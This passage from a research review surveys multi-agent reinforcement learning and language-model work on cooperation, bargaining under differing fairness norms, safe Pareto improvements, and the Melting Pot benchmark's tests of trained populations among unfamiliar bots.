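None of these experiments replaced a partner's policy partway through a game. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) came closer by switching the partner between cooperative and defecting policies without telling the agent, although many episodes passed between switches. The agent used a recurrent network to estimate from recent observations how cooperative its partner was, then mixed its own cooperative and defecting policies to be slightly more cooperative than that estimate.

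In a game where each player prefers a different fruit, the partner switched policies every 110 episodes. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected. The results were similar in a version of Gathering where players could remove each other with a beam. The agent detected the partner's policy less accurately when the partner switched more often, because the partner could have switched again by the time the agent had adjusted.

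In Gathering, each new reading had a weight of only 2% in the agent's running estimate. If the partner suddenly changed its policy, the estimate would take about 34 readings to move halfway to its new value. A higher weight would speed this up but let single misreadings change the agent's behaviour.

The test also has a weakness. The partner switched policies on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent did, so an agent that cared only about its own reward would do best by always defecting. A partner that switched to tit-for-tat instead of constant cooperation would give the agent a selfish reason to detect the change and return to cooperation.

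*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that when the opponent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma switched from cooperating to defecting, the language-model agent's cooperation rate dropped by about 20% and then slowly recovered. The paper interprets this as the agent learning that defection had become the best choice, but in that case its cooperation should have stayed low. Returning to cooperation with a constant defector looks more like a failure to adapt.

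Adapting is easier when partners share a goal. *CooT* (2025) tested an agent in Overcooked's Coordination Ring by suddenly replacing its partner with one that had different habits, such as avoiding picking up dishes. The agent took 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to perform as well as it did when paired with the new partner from the start. It only had to learn the new partner's habits and didn't need to protect itself from exploitation.

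Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no learning algorithm reliably learns to cooperate with all adaptive partners in a repeated game, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. A game with two levers illustrates the difficulty. One possible partner matches the agent's choice forever if the agent starts with lever A, but otherwise pulls levers at random forever. Another does the same for lever B. The agent can't tell them apart before its first move, and whichever lever it pulls, it permanently loses the chance to coordinate with one of them. Any guarantee of cooperation therefore depends on assumptions about how the partner adapts.

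### Adapting within a single game

A network with memory can adapt to a partner without changing its weights, by using the history of the game. This is called in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a team at Google trained such networks in a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Players got 1 point each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator got −1.

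Each network played half of its games against another learner. In the other half, its partner had fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The networks had to work out which kind of partner they were playing from the partner's moves alone.

The team tried a standard policy-gradient method and a second method that trained a network to predict the rest of the game and used simulated games to improve its choices. Under both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten random seeds. This is surprising because the random partners rarely reward cooperation. If such a partner looked only at the agent's last move, cooperating would be the better long-run reply in one case in eight.

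Two ablations ended in mutual defection. In one, the networks trained only with other learners. In the other, they trained with the full mix of partners but were told at the start which kind of partner they faced, along with the probabilities of any random partner. Cooperation therefore required both a variety of partners and a reason to adapt to them during the game.

To explain how adapting could lead to cooperation, the team separated the process into stages:

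1. They trained a network only against random partners. It learned to identify each partner during a game and move towards the best response.
2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, keeping the larger share of the rewards.
3. They paired two networks that had learned extortion and let both continue training. Each influenced the other to cooperate more during the game, and the weight updates then reinforced this cooperation.

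The networks in the third stage could still adapt, both within a game and through further training, so each could benefit from influencing the other. Two copies of a fixed extortion strategy, by contrast, end up defecting against each other.

The second-stage results show that adaptability can be a weakness. With the standard method, the new network earned about 1.25 points per round against its frozen partner, more than the 1 point for mutual cooperation. With the prediction-based method, it earned about 0.9, which was more than its partner earned but less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

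A partner's adaptability can also give a learner a reason to stop defecting. Nothing an agent does can make a constant defector cooperate, but a partner that adapts may cooperate more if that increases its reward. Whether adaptability leads to cooperation or exploitation depends on whether each agent can influence the other. A frozen agent facing an opponent trained specifically against it is like the exploited network in the second stage.

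The third stage was also less reliable with the standard method. Pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the seed. The team didn't report training new opponents against the final cooperative agents, so we don't know whether those agents had become harder to extort. The random partners kept the same probabilities for all 100 rounds, so an agent could learn to identify its partner early and give less weight to later evidence. That would leave it badly prepared for a partner that suddenly changed its policy.

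### Learners that change at different speeds

How fast each agent learns can matter as much as how it responds. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 selfish learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs $c$ and gives the partner $b$. Each learner again cooperates with probability $p$ after its partner cooperates and probability $q$ after its partner defects. They call $p$ reciprocity and $q$ forgiveness.

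With these payoffs, and with later rounds counting fully, cooperating more pays when the partner's strategy satisfies

$$b(p-q) > c$$

At each step, every agent played all the others and adjusted its strategy in the direction that most improved its average payoff. All agents in one population had a learning rate of 0.2, while rates in the other varied between 0.01 and 0.39. With $b = 1$, $c = 1/2$ and random starting strategies, few agents rewarded cooperation at first, so both populations began to move towards defection.

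The population ended in constant defection when all its members learned at the same rate, but reached generous tit-for-tat when their learning rates varied. Forgiveness collapsed in both cases, but in the varied population some of the slowest learners were still highly reciprocal when it did. Once the others had stopped forgiving, these slow learners made cooperation profitable enough for the rest to become more reciprocal, and forgiveness later returned.

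Wolfe and Plotkin tested when variation in learning rates matters by changing the rates after forgiveness had collapsed. The varied population still became cooperative when given equal, sufficiently low rates at that point, but giving the equal-rate population varied rates did not restore cooperation. The variation had its effect earlier, by preserving reciprocal strategies that fast learning would have removed.

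In the cooperative outcome, in the limit of very rare mistakes, the population settles at full reciprocity ($p=1$) and a forgiveness of $q=1-c/b$, which is 1/2 here. There, $b(p-q)$ equals $c$, so an agent earns the same whether it cooperates or defects. If forgiveness rises slightly above this level, defecting pays, and some agents begin to exploit the others. The rest become less forgiving in response.

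When all agents learned at the same rate, a disturbance like this returned the population to constant defection. When learning rates varied, cooperation also broke down at first, but slow learners again preserved enough reciprocity to restore it. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed each kind of population 500 times, changing the strategies of random groups of agents by random amounts. Every population with varied rates returned to full reciprocity, and none with equal rates did.

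Adding a little random noise to the updates also led a population with equal learning rates to something close to generous tit-for-tat. Group size mattered too. Populations of 10 had mixed outcomes over much of the range of settings tested, and when Wolfe and Plotkin simulated only two noisy learners, the pair still ended in mutual defection.

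## Can agents trained on different ideas of fairness cooperate?

Reciprocity helps two agents only if they agree on which outcome counts as cooperation. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious candidate, but many other games have several outcomes that both players prefer to no agreement, and the players rank them differently. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study such games, called bargaining problems, in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. A bargaining problem has at least two efficient equilibria, and the players disagree about which is better. An equilibrium is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

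### A game with more than one fair outcome

Suppose two people want to go to a concert together, and each has to choose between Bach and Stravinsky without knowing the other's choice. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The players only have to agree on an outcome, and neither gains by going alone, so this isn't a social dilemma. A developer who wants a fair agent has to decide which outcome it should aim for. The developer can use a welfare function, a rule that ranks joint outcomes, but different welfare functions lead to different choices. The players could also toss a coin that both can see, which gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

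| Outcome | Total payoff | Worst-off player's payoff | Product of payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose Bach | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin toss | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The total payoff is highest with Bach, the worst-off player's payoff is highest with Stravinsky, and the product of the two players' payoffs is highest with a fair coin flip between them. If the coin picks Bach with probability $p$, the product is $(2+2p)(2-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$.

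The answers can also depend on the units. If we triple player 2's payoffs, as if measuring them on a finer scale, Bach gives 4 and 3 while Stravinsky gives 2 and 6. Stravinsky now gives the highest total, and of the two concerts, Bach gives the worse-off player more. A fair coin toss still gives the highest product.

Some bargaining problems are easier. If Bach gave the two players 3 and 2 and Stravinsky gave them 2 and 3, every impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player is which, would accept a fair coin toss. Impartiality can also rule out unreasonable demands. If one outcome gave the players 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function would pick the second, although both are efficient. The hard cases are asymmetric games with several reasonable answers. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when agents have trained separately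 on inconsistent welfare functions.

If player 1 maximises the total payoff and player 2 maximises the worst-off player's payoff, player 1 always chooses Bach, player 2 always chooses Stravinsky, and both get nothing. The same happens if they swap welfare functions. Player 1 then insists on Stravinsky and player 2 on Bach, although each would earn more by agreeing to the other's choice, so the failure doesn't require selfishness.

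### Cross-play in four games

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in the four games below. They used the opponent-shaping method LOLA and a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat whose cooperative policy can maximise any chosen welfare function.

| Game | Can a player gain by defecting? | Is there more than one fair outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
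| Repeated concert game | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the asymmetric Coin Game, two coins appear at a time. Both players have to step on the "cooperation coin" together to collect it, which benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff, but a more equal arrangement lets the disadvantaged player take some disagreement coins without being punished.

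The tit-for-tat agents maximised either the total payoff or an inequity-averse welfare function, which is the total minus $\beta$ times the gap between the players' recent rewards. In a single round of the concert game, the second function gives $5-3\beta$ for Bach and 4 for Stravinsky, so it favours Stravinsky when $\beta$ is above 1/3.

Scoring the results with either welfare function would have favoured one side. Stastny and colleagues therefore scored each pair of policies $\pi$ by the welfare function that rated it most highly:

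$$\text{score}(\pi) = \max_{w}\ \frac{w(\pi)-w_{\text{fail}}}{w_{\text{best}}-w_{\text{fail}}}$$

The maximum is over the welfare functions $w$ used in the experiment. For each function, $w_{\text{fail}}$ is its value when cooperation fails and $w_{\text{best}}$ is the highest value any pair of policies can reach. If the two functions are the total payoff and the worst-off player's payoff, Bach and Stravinsky each score 1, the coin toss scores 0.9 and a mismatch scores 0. The score measures whether the players reached a reasonable agreement, not whom it favoured.

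In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and a lot when they had different ones.

The successes count against any general claim that learned cooperation is brittle, because these agents had never met and still cooperated in games where each could have gained by defecting. Pricing agents, by contrast, lost nearly all their collusion in a similar test. But Stastny and colleagues' test was fairly easy, since both partners were trained with the same algorithm and settings.

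The failures are less uniform than the overall result suggests. LOLA doesn't take a welfare function as an input, so Stastny and colleagues sorted its agents after training by the outcomes they reached. In the concert game, agents from different runs had settled on different concerts. They weren't trained on any idea of fairness, so their failure is closer to a clash of arbitrary conventions, although each convention favours a different player. In the asymmetric Coin Game, most LOLA agents reached fairly equal outcomes. The researchers labelled agents with slightly less equal outcomes "utilitarian", and pairing them with the others did little extra harm.

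The tit-for-tat results are therefore the clearest test of normative disagreement. Even there, Stastny and colleagues discarded concert-game runs in which agents trained to maximise the total had learned to choose Stravinsky. Discarding these runs makes sense for studying what happens when agents hold different norms, but it hides how often training fails to produce the norm the developer chose.

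### Checking for a different norm before punishing

The tit-for-tat agents failed in different ways in the two bargaining games. In the concert game, they didn't react when a partner deviated. If player 1 expects Bach and player 2 chooses Stravinsky, player 2 gets 0 instead of 1. Tit-for-tat punishes partners that gain by deviating, and player 2 has lost, so player 1 keeps choosing Bach. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the agents punished partners that took a disagreement coin to even out the rewards, mistaking them for defectors.

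Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened in the game. A norm here consists of a way to behave, a rule for detecting deviations and a way to punish them. Their agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and works as follows:

1. It starts by following one welfare function from the set.
2. If its partner deviates, it checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function. If so, it doesn't punish, and picks again from its own set at random.
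3. If the deviation looks like ordinary defection, it punishes as before.

Picking at random prevents the agents from getting stuck in a cycle where both switch and clash again. If two flexible agents clash over Bach and Stravinsky and both pick again at random, they match with probability 1/2 on each try, so they need two more tries on average.

The table gives the scores in the asymmetric Coin Game. Rows show the agent in one seat and columns the agent in the other.

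| | Total payoff only | Inequity-averse only | Accepts both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total payoff only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making one agent flexible raises the score from 0.12 to either 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it is. In the concert game, too, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of welfare functions did not overlap.

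In the table, disagreement was harmful in only one of the two role assignments. With the roles reversed, agents with the same two welfare functions scored 0.92. The likely reason is that the cooperation coin favours one player. An inequity-averse player in the disadvantaged role takes disagreement coins and its partner punishes it, whereas one that cares only about the total leaves those coins alone and is not punished. Averaging the two assignments would give 0.52 and hide this difference.

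### Why flexibility can be exploited

A flexible agent paired with an inflexible one changes its choice until it matches its partner's, so it ends up with the outcome its partner insists on. In the concert game, suppose each developer can deploy an agent that insists on its own favourite concert or one that accepts either. Two flexible agents end up at each concert half the time. The average payoffs, ignoring the rounds lost before the agents match, are as follows.

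| | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky | Player 2 is flexible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 insists on Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Against a flexible partner, insisting raises player 1's payoff from 3 to 4 and player 2's from 1.5 to 2. Against an insistent partner, each player does better by being flexible. These payoffs make this a game of Chicken, so the developers face a bargaining problem of their own. If neither can tell what the other will deploy, the game has an equilibrium in which each chooses an insistent agent a third of the time. Both agents then insist in one game out of nine, and in those games both players get nothing.

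*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports this pattern in simulations of a similar game. One type of player kept choosing its favourite even when it earned nothing. When two such players met, they never coordinated, but against every kind of learning agent, this type of player got its preferred outcome because the learners adapted.

The damage to a flexible agent is limited because it accepts only outcomes that some welfare function in its set recommends. An agent with impartial welfare functions, for example, would reject a demand for payoffs of 1 and 11 when 15 and 10 are available. In the concert game a flexible agent always gets something, whereas an unconditional cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma can end up with nothing. But a selfish developer can still choose whichever respectable principle favors its own agent, such as maximizing total payoff if the agent is player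 1 or equality if it is player 2.

Stastny and colleagues also argue that no policy can avoid the trade-off entirely. Suppose player 1's policy is part of an equilibrium that leads to Bach, and player 2's is part of an equilibrium that leads to Stravinsky. If player 1's policy averaged more than 2 against player 2's, player 1 would gain by switching to it in the Stravinsky equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, player 2 can't average more than 1. The two policies can therefore earn at most 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. A policy that does better against such partners can no longer be part of its own equilibrium, so some partner can exploit it.

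Two policies can also do much worse than this limit. If each responds to any deviation from its own norm by punishing forever, each will punish the other for following a different norm.

### Making stubbornness unprofitable

An older proposal accepts part of this loss to remove the incentive to insist. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggests that an agent should accept a deal it considers unfair only if its partner also gets less than the partner would in the deal the agent considers fair. Suppose an agent thinks 12 points each is fair, and both players get 8 if they fail to agree. It should refuse 11 for itself and 13 for its partner, because accepting would reward the partner for claiming a different idea of fairness. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for its partner, because the partner would have done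 better with 12 each.

In the concert game, player 1 considers payoffs of 4 and 1 fair, so it accepts less than 4 only if player 2 gets less than 1. Player 2 considers 2 and 2 fair, so it accepts less than 2 only if player 1 gets less than 2. They can therefore agree on payoffs just below 2 and 1. A shared lottery that picks Bach, Stravinsky or a missed meeting with equal probability would give average payoffs of exactly 2 and 1. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player exactly what the other considers fair for it, which also leads to 2 and 1.

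The two versions give players different incentives. Under Armstrong's rule, a player's own idea of fairness affects only its partner's payoff, so the player could harm its partner, or threaten to, without lowering its own payoff. Under Yudkowsky's rule, doing this would also lower the player's own payoff, but two agents that honestly disagree lose slightly more than they would under Armstrong's.

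*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited and choosing an efficient outcome from the overlap. In one example, full cooperation would give both players 1, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and its partner 0.8. For every point a player falls short of 1.1, it wants its partner to fall 0.1 points below 0.8. Solving $u = 0.8 - 0.1(1.1-u)$ for each player's payoff $u$ gives about 0.77, almost a quarter less than each would have received from full cooperation.

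These rules assume that agents can find and enforce the compromise. Letting agents read each other's code doesn't guarantee that they can. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers two AI systems that could each promise to drop a demand for 60% of some resource if the other has made an incompatible demand. Each might refuse, because the other could exploit the promise by demanding more.

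DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose a way around this for programs that can read each other's code. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Here, each program keeps its demand. If the demands clash, each program announces a set of other outcomes it would accept, and the programs pick an efficient outcome that appears in every set.

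The programs avoid rewarding stubbornness by restricting these sets. In the concert game, player 1 can offer outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1, which is what player 2 would get by agreeing to Bach. Player 2 therefore gains nothing by refusing Bach and waiting for the fallback. Player 2 offers outcomes that give player 1 exactly 2. The sets overlap at payoffs of 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, which Armstrong's rule also selects. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee at least these payoffs.

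One of these assumptions is that a partner won't respond to the offer by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni now acknowledges that the published algorithm makes the offer unconditionally, which "invites exploitation", because a partner has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. He suggests offering the fallback only to partners that don't do this, but says the fix still needs to be formally checked. Developers may also make higher demands from the start if they know a clash will be less harmful.

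Reading code precisely is also a demanding requirement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead studies promises that players can see being broken as they watch the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. These may better suit agents from different developers, but the agents still need a way to make them binding.

None of these proposals fully avoids the trade-off. In the concert game, the guaranteed payoffs of 2 and 1 add up to 3, compared with 4 for Stravinsky and 5 for Bach. In return, the agents are protected from getting nothing.

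### Negotiation between language models

Language models show a similar contrast between games with one cooperative outcome and games with several. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, cites a finding that models of the time cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Battle of the Sexes (the concert game). *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that language models mostly coordinated in Battle of the Sexes, but that coordination dropped sharply when researchers prompted them to be selfish. Whether a model can solve a bargaining problem may therefore depend heavily on its instructions.

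Many models have been too flexible in price negotiations. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared three types of negotiator in the same trading game. Language models accepted most offers, people made concessions to be fair, and agents built to maximise their expected gain often rejected offers. Total gains could be similar despite these differences in behaviour.

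Training can increase this flexibility by accident. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a model learned from examples to be selective about deals, but reinforcement learning then made it less selective. The reward was 0 whether the model accepted a deal worse than none or walked away from it, so the training did not favor walking away. The paper also warns that training against one fixed opponent may teach a model to exploit that opponent instead of negotiating well in general.

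Training can also make a model a tougher negotiator. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer and tested it against a seller that begged for a better price. The trained buyer closed fewer deals than GPT-5.4 without reasoning (76.6% vs. 86.1%) but scored higher for the surplus it captured (0.70 vs. 0.40). Toughness worked better against this seller, but another tough negotiator might not give way as easily, and the test doesn't show what would happen if two such models met.

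Recognising what a partner wants doesn't solve the problem either. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave language models information about their partner's preferences in negotiations over several issues. The models represented these preferences accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements. A norm-adaptive agent that identified its partner's idea of fairness would likewise still have to decide when to give way.

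Bargaining between unfamiliar agents can still succeed almost every time. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) entered an agent in a live arena with more than 450 others. The agent reached agreement in 99% of its bargaining games and got 49% of the payoff on average. An even split may have been an obvious compromise there, as a fair coin toss is in a symmetric game. The agent's rank went from 11th to 4th and then to 96th within two days in late August, although its bargaining policy hadn't changed, because its rating depended on which other agents were playing at the time.

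## How do trained populations fare among unfamiliar agents?

An agent that joins a new group may meet many strangers at once, and how well it performs can depend on whether they outnumber the agents it knows. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark to measure this. The benchmark's first version had 21 games and about 85 test scenarios.

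Researchers can train a population in a game however they like. They then freeze the policies and place them among bots that the population has never encountered. The tested agents are in the majority in some scenarios and in the minority in others. Another test uses no bots and makes every player a copy of one policy, to see what happens if everyone behaves the same way. The score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the bots.

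### A Prisoner's Dilemma for eight players

In one of the games, eight players walk around a map collecting green "cooperate" tokens and red "defect" tokens. When one player hits another with a beam, the two play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and each player's mix of tokens determines its move. A player with three green tokens and one red counts as three-quarters cooperative, so against a player with only red tokens it gets 0.25 points and the other player gets 3.25. The player with the lower payoff then leaves for 200 of the game's 1,000 steps. If the payoffs are equal, the player that was hit leaves.

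Leibo and colleagues trained populations with three learning algorithms, once on each agent's own reward and once on the group's average reward. These are the scores for V-MPO, which had the best overall results.

| Who plays | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight agents that trained together | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Eight copies of one agent | 7.2 | 18.3 |
| Six agents and two cooperating bots | 10.8 | 13.8 |
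| Six agents and two defecting bots | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Four agents and four bots that seek out cooperators | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| One agent and seven cooperating bots | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| One agent and seven bots that forgive one defection | 33.3 | 10.1 |
| One agent and seven bots that forgive none | 24.1 | 9.1 |

Two defecting bots eliminated the advantage of the prosocial agents, whose average reward fell by two thirds even though six of the eight players still came from the same population. The selfish agents lost almost no reward, because they had already been defecting against each other.

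The largest gaps, however, appear when a single agent visits bots that are willing to cooperate. The selfish visitor earned about three times as much among seven cooperators as among agents like itself. According to the scenario's description, a rational visitor should exploit these bots, so the high score rewards exploitation.

The prosocial visitor's 6.0 is harder to explain, since no agent in that group was trying to exploit it. The rule for equal payoffs may be part of the reason. When two cooperators meet, the one that fires first stays in the game. An agent trained on the group's reward has little incentive to fire first, but the test counts only its own reward.

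The last two rows also show that retaliation did little to protect the bots. A bot stops cooperating once others have defected on it too often, so the designers thought the best plan was probably to cooperate until near the end. Yet the selfish agents, which had learned to defect in training, did much better than the prosocial ones. Each bot reacts only to defections in its own encounters, so a visitor can exploit one after another before they have all turned against it. Making the bots forgive no defections, instead of one, cut the selfish visitor's score from 33.3 to 24.1.

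### Where shared reward helps and where it hurts

Training on shared reward gave lower scores than training on individual reward, on average across the benchmark. Leibo and colleagues conclude that maximising collective reward often produces policies less robust to new social situations. The results for each game suggest several causes.

The clearest loss of robustness is in the open-field version of Commons Harvest, which has 16 players. Among themselves, prosocial V-MPO agents averaged 65.7 apples each and selfish ones 16.3. With two greedy, aggressive bots in the group, the averages were 24.5 and 16.2. With six such bots, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones, averaging 13.4 apples to their 15.9. The selfish agents' score barely changed because they stripped the field regardless of who else was there. The prosocial agents did better among themselves because they showed restraint,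 which a small minority of bots could exploit.

Hostile strangers weren't always the problem. In another version of Commons Harvest, apples grow in rooms with two entrances, and two players have to guard a room together. The researchers trained some bots to be good partners that guard one entrance and pick apples only on their own side.

| Tested agents | Bots | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward |
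| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 4 good partners | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| 8 | 8 good partners | 28.3 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 12 good partners | 35.1 | 4.6 |
| 14 | 2 aggressive bots | 24.8 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 6 aggressive bots | 38.7 | 52.1 |

The prosocial agents did well against aggressive bots as long as they had enough familiar partners, but their scores collapsed when helpful strangers outnumbered them. This looks more like cooperation that relies on shared conventions than like generosity that others exploit.

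The Stag Hunt results support the same conclusion. Prosocial agents trained with OPRE, an algorithm designed for games with several agents, averaged 41.6 points among themselves, 16.4 as visitors to stag hunters and 2.4 as visitors to hare hunters. Selfish OPRE agents averaged 29.5, 34.1 and 26.4 in the same three settings. Leibo and colleagues say that the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, which made them exploitable by defectors. That may explain the result with hare hunters, but not the one with stag hunters, who were cooperating. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation for the concert game, where players cannot defect.

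Sometimes the prosocial agents had learned less than the selfish ones. In Territory: Open, where players claim parts of a map, prosocial V-MPO agents averaged 23.0 points before they met any bots, compared with 62.6 for selfish agents. When agents share rewards, each has difficulty learning which of its own actions helped, and some contribute very little. In such cases, a low score with strangers reflects the training more than the change of partners.

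Cleanup is the main exception to the overall result. Selfish learners never learned to clean the water and scored 0 among themselves, while prosocial V-MPO agents averaged 188.6. The prosocial agents also did better alongside bots that clean only if others do. But their cooperation was fragile too:

- When three bots that never clean replaced three of the seven players, the remaining prosocial agents averaged 28.4.
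- When seven copies of one prosocial policy played together, they averaged 13.5, presumably because the original population had split into agents that mostly cleaned and agents that mostly ate.

Selfish agents also show this second weakness. In a chemistry game where players have to keep two cycles of reactions running, selfish OPRE agents averaged 237.9 points among themselves but only 1.5 when every player was a copy of the same policy.

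Cleanup also shows that agents can score well while contributing nothing. When three selfish V-MPO agents joined four bots that did most of the cleaning, they averaged 280.5 points. With OPRE, selfish agents outscored prosocial ones in this scenario, 330.6 to 290.7. The designers describe eating while the bots clean as the right choice, and it does earn the most, but the same selfish populations produced no apples when they played only among themselves.

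Each algorithm had only one training run per game and type of reward, so small differences mean little. The pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma is more reliable because the ranking of selfish and prosocial agents was the same for all three algorithms in every scenario.

### Whose reward counts

Defecting against a cooperator raises an agent's payoff from 3 to 4 and lowers its partner's from 3 to 0. Melting Pot averages payoffs over the tested agents only, so the partner's 3-point loss counts if the partner is another tested agent but not if it is a bot. The same move can therefore lower the score in one scenario and raise it in another.

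Leibo and colleagues also measured the bots' rewards in scenarios where the bots were at least as numerous as the tested agents. Although prosocial agents often earned less than selfish ones among unfamiliar bots, the bots earned more on average with prosocial agents. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents hadn't learned the task well enough to be useful partners. In Chicken, prosocial agents greatly increased the bots' average reward but made the bots' rewards slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a prosocial agent to exploit.

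The bots are themselves a limitation. Most are reinforcement learners trained with special rewards, such as a reward for collecting only "cooperate" tokens. For more complicated behaviour, the researchers trained a network to carry out several simple goals and wrote rules for switching between them. They checked candidate bots in 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, some of them unfamiliar. A bot that passes can still respond badly to an agent unlike those it has met, and its failure then lowers the tested agent's score. The bots also have frozen policies, so the scenarios don't include an opponent that learns to exploit the tested agents.

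### What Melting Pot 2.0 changed

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the benchmark to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios and added games in which players have different roles. They trained each type of population three times per game instead of once.

Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they now had the best results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games, as well as in Cleanup and two versions of Commons Harvest. In 2021, selfish agents had done better in most of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and nearly all of the Stag Hunt ones. Agapiou and colleagues had changed the games, the scenarios and the training setup, so the reversal has no single obvious cause. Still, the reversal makes the 2021 result weak evidence that prosocial training generally makes agents less robust in social dilemmas.

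The ranking of the algorithms changed too. A3C, the simplest, went from last to first, and Agapiou and colleagues think this was mainly because they added a component that rescales rewards during training. If they are right, a difference between two populations' scores may have little to do with their social abilities.

They also warn about how the benchmark converts rewards into scores. An agent that moves at random is meant to mark the bottom of the scale, and a selfish agent trained directly in the test scenario the top. In the Coin Game, random play loses so many points that every trained population appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the bots' way.

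### The contest and its winners

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on Melting Pot that the NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted in 2023. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funded it, counts 672 submissions from 117 teams. In the last phase, the organisers tested 26 entries on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The entries averaged about 1.2 on a scale where 1 was the score of the best baseline agent.

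Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, asked whether the best entries had won by cooperating well. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it made, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the 16 labels, dropping duplicates and any label that went with higher scores. They then fitted a statistical model to each entry's results:

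$$\text{expected score} = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-d_j)\,\rho + d_j\,\theta_j\big]$$

Here $d_j$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet that demand, and $\rho$ is its "base chance", which applies whenever a demand is absent. Scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a broad range of possible values for each ability and uses the scores to narrow that range.

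Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.8 and a reciprocity of 0.4. Its expected score is $0.8^7 = 0.21$ in a scenario with none of the seven demands and $0.8^6 \times 0.4 = 0.10$ in one that demands only reciprocity. An entry whose scores drop in the scenarios that demand reciprocity therefore gets a low reciprocity estimate from the model.

Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, so they did better in scenarios that made no social demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Team 1's three entries, which outscored many others, had an estimated reciprocity of only 0.41 to 0.42, although their ability as visitors was close to the maximum. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability.

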